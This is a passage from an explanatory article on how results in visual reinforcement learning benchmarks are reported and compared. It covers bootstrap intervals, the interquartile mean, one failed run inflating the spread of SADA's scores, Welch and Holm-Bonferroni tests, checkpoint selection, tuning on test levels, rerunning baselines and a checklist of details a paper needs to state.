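The other is the stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change with new runs. For each task, the software draws $N$ scores at random from that task's $N$ runs, with replacement, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the overall score, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were too narrow with only three runs per task.

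Park and colleagues use both tools, with ten runs per method. VIGOR's interval (773.6 to 781.5) is entirely above SRM's (747.2 to 756.7), so its lead on this set of tests is unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that VIGOR ranks first on every task is weaker, because it leads by only 746.0 to 745.7 on Cartpole Swingup.

The interquartile mean can hide a complete failure on geometric tests. It discards the lowest quarter of the scores, and camera position supplies only a seventh of all scores. If an agent earns 850 on every test in the other six categories and zero whenever the camera moves, its mean falls to 729, but its interquartile mean over all the tests is still 850. To show how well an agent handles geometric changes, the interquartile mean has to be computed separately for the geometric tests.

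### One failed run in five

When Almuzairee and colleagues trained SADA on geometric augmentations only, it scored 728 ± 369 on Walker Walk at the easy rotation level. The large standard deviation may come from one failed run out of five, as with SADA's Cup Catch score, so quite possibly no run scored near 728.

Suppose four runs earn a high return $h$ and one earns a low return $l$. The mean and standard deviation are then

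$$\frac{4h+l}{5} = 728, \qquad \frac{h-l}{\sqrt5} = 369,$$

which gives $h \approx 893$ and $l \approx 68$. A return of 68 is close to that of a walker that never learned to walk.

The other geometric levels support this reading. Their scores are 729 ± 367, 740 ± 374, 636 ± 324, 678 ± 345 and 356 ± 183, so the standard deviation is always about half the mean, as it would be if one run had failed on everything. A run that could walk but could not cope with shifts would have done well on at least the rotation levels. The low mean therefore probably reflects a failure in training more than a weakness under rotation. The six levels are also not independent evidence, because the same five agents took all the tests.

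The choice of statistic changes the conclusion. SADA trained on all six augmentations scores 808 ± 90 at this level, so adding photometric augmentations improved robustness to rotation when judged by the mean, but reduced it when judged by the interquartile mean of the reconstructed scores, 893. An engineer who can train several agents and keep the best would care about the 893, while one who can train only one would care about the one-in-five chance of failure. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show both.

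Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate. Bootstrapping the reconstructed scores gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 400 to 890 for the mean. If the true failure rate is one in five, an experiment with three runs has a 51 percent chance of containing no failures ($0.8^3$). The chance is 33 percent with five runs and 11 percent with ten.

Almuzairee and colleagues compare methods with Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. For equal numbers of runs it divides the difference in means by its standard error:

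$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}.$$

Naive augmentation scores 431 ± 41 in the same test. SADA leads by 297 points, but the standard error of that difference is 166, so $t$ is only 1.8 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.07. On Cheetah Run, a smaller lead of 240 points gives a $t$ of 6.5 because scores vary little between runs.

Each comparison tests SADA against three other methods, which raises the chance of at least one false positive. The Holm-Bonferroni method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.0167, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. On Walker Walk at the hard shift level, the rounded scores give p-values of about 0.007, 0.015 and 0.04. All three are below their thresholds, so SADA counts as significantly better than all three methods there, even though one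 of its runs apparently failed.

A missing asterisk is easy to misread. Almuzairee and colleagues incorrectly write that a p-value above 0.05 indicates that the first method's mean is significantly less than or equal to the second's. A lead of 297 points with a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that SADA is better, and no evidence that it is equal or worse. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests partly because readers often mistake a lack of significance for a lack of effect. They prefer to report the size of the difference with an interval around it.

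### Choosing the best score

The rule for choosing which score to report can affect a benchmark result more than the method being tested. Most papers on the 26 Atari games reported performance at the end of training, but the CURL paper reported the highest evaluation score reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to an older algorithm, DER, its scores rose far above those published for CURL, so DER was the better algorithm when both were scored the same way.

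Tuning on a public test set has a similar effect and is harder to detect. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings, each with five runs and the standard error of 46 points from the example above. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 70 points above the true value on average. If the researcher chose that setting by its score on the rotation levels, the published rotation score includes those 70 points, while the score of a baseline with fixed settings is not inflated in this way.

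Most methods have settings to tune. *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* switches on 5 of the 11 new layers in DrQ during training, and lists the need to experiment with this number as a limitation. Yuan and colleagues ran a small grid search for some algorithms, and their settings for SGQN vary from task to task. Neither practice is improper in itself, but it matters whether the settings were chosen using the levels that later supplied the results.

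A field can overfit to a test set even if no single researcher does, because methods that happen to suit the benchmark get published and extended while others are dropped. Yuan and colleagues had this risk in mind when they warned about routinely validating new algorithms on the same few benchmarks. In their tests on RL-ViGen, several methods with leading scores elsewhere did less well. Overfitting could explain this, but RL-ViGen's tasks are also different, and some are harder.

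New test levels help only until researchers start tuning on them. A benchmark would stay useful for longer if researchers tuned on one set of angles or camera positions and kept another for a single final evaluation.

### Rerunning the baselines

Researchers most often deal with mismatched setups by rerunning the older methods. Yuan and colleagues put eight algorithms into one codebase with a shared optimisation scheme, because earlier papers had built their methods on different base agents. *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* rebuilt SVEA on DrQ-v2 so that both methods shared a base agent on the harder tasks.

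Rebuilding a baseline can turn it into a different method. Yuan and colleagues removed the second, slowly updated encoder from CURL, and their version learned about as fast as DrQ-v2, better than earlier papers had reported for CURL. For the robot-hand tasks, they rebuilt all the methods on an algorithm called VRL3, which has its own protection against unstable value estimates. Strong augmentation usually slows learning, but it did little harm there. The versions of SVEA tested on the robot hand and on Walker Walk therefore have little in common beyond the underlying idea.

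Park and colleagues stayed closer to the original implementations, running official code or RL-ViGen's versions and keeping the settings specific to each method. They left out methods with large, unexplained differences between reproduced and published scores. This keeps broken baselines out of the comparison, but it also removes evidence of how unreliable published scores can be. Their eight baselines do not include SADA, so there is still no direct comparison between SADA and VIGOR. The two methods' averages, 690 and 777.6 respectively, come from different tests and can't be used to rank them.

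Rerunning methods also takes a lot of computing time. A Control Suite run took Park and colleagues about 48 hours on one graphics card. Nine methods, six tasks and ten seeds make 540 runs, or about three years on a single card. This helps explain why other researchers copy numbers from earlier tables.

Reporting scores by category takes no extra work and lets readers who care about cameras apply their own weights. The weighting example above was possible only because Almuzairee and colleagues publish separate geometric and photometric averages, along with scores for every task and level.

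### What a paper has to state

For others to compare a geometric result with their own, the paper needs to give:

- the transformation itself (a warped image or a moved camera), its range in degrees, pixels or metres, and how the test samples from that range
- how the software fills empty borders, and whether the view changes during an episode
- the version of the benchmark's code, with any alterations
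- every training augmentation and its range, including the small shifts
- the base agent, encoder, image size, frame stack, action repeat and number of training steps
- the return on each task in the ordinary view and on each geometric level, before any averaging with photometric levels
- the score of every training run, and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test
- which test levels, if any, influenced the choice of settings
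- which baseline scores come from new runs, and what changed in the baselines' code
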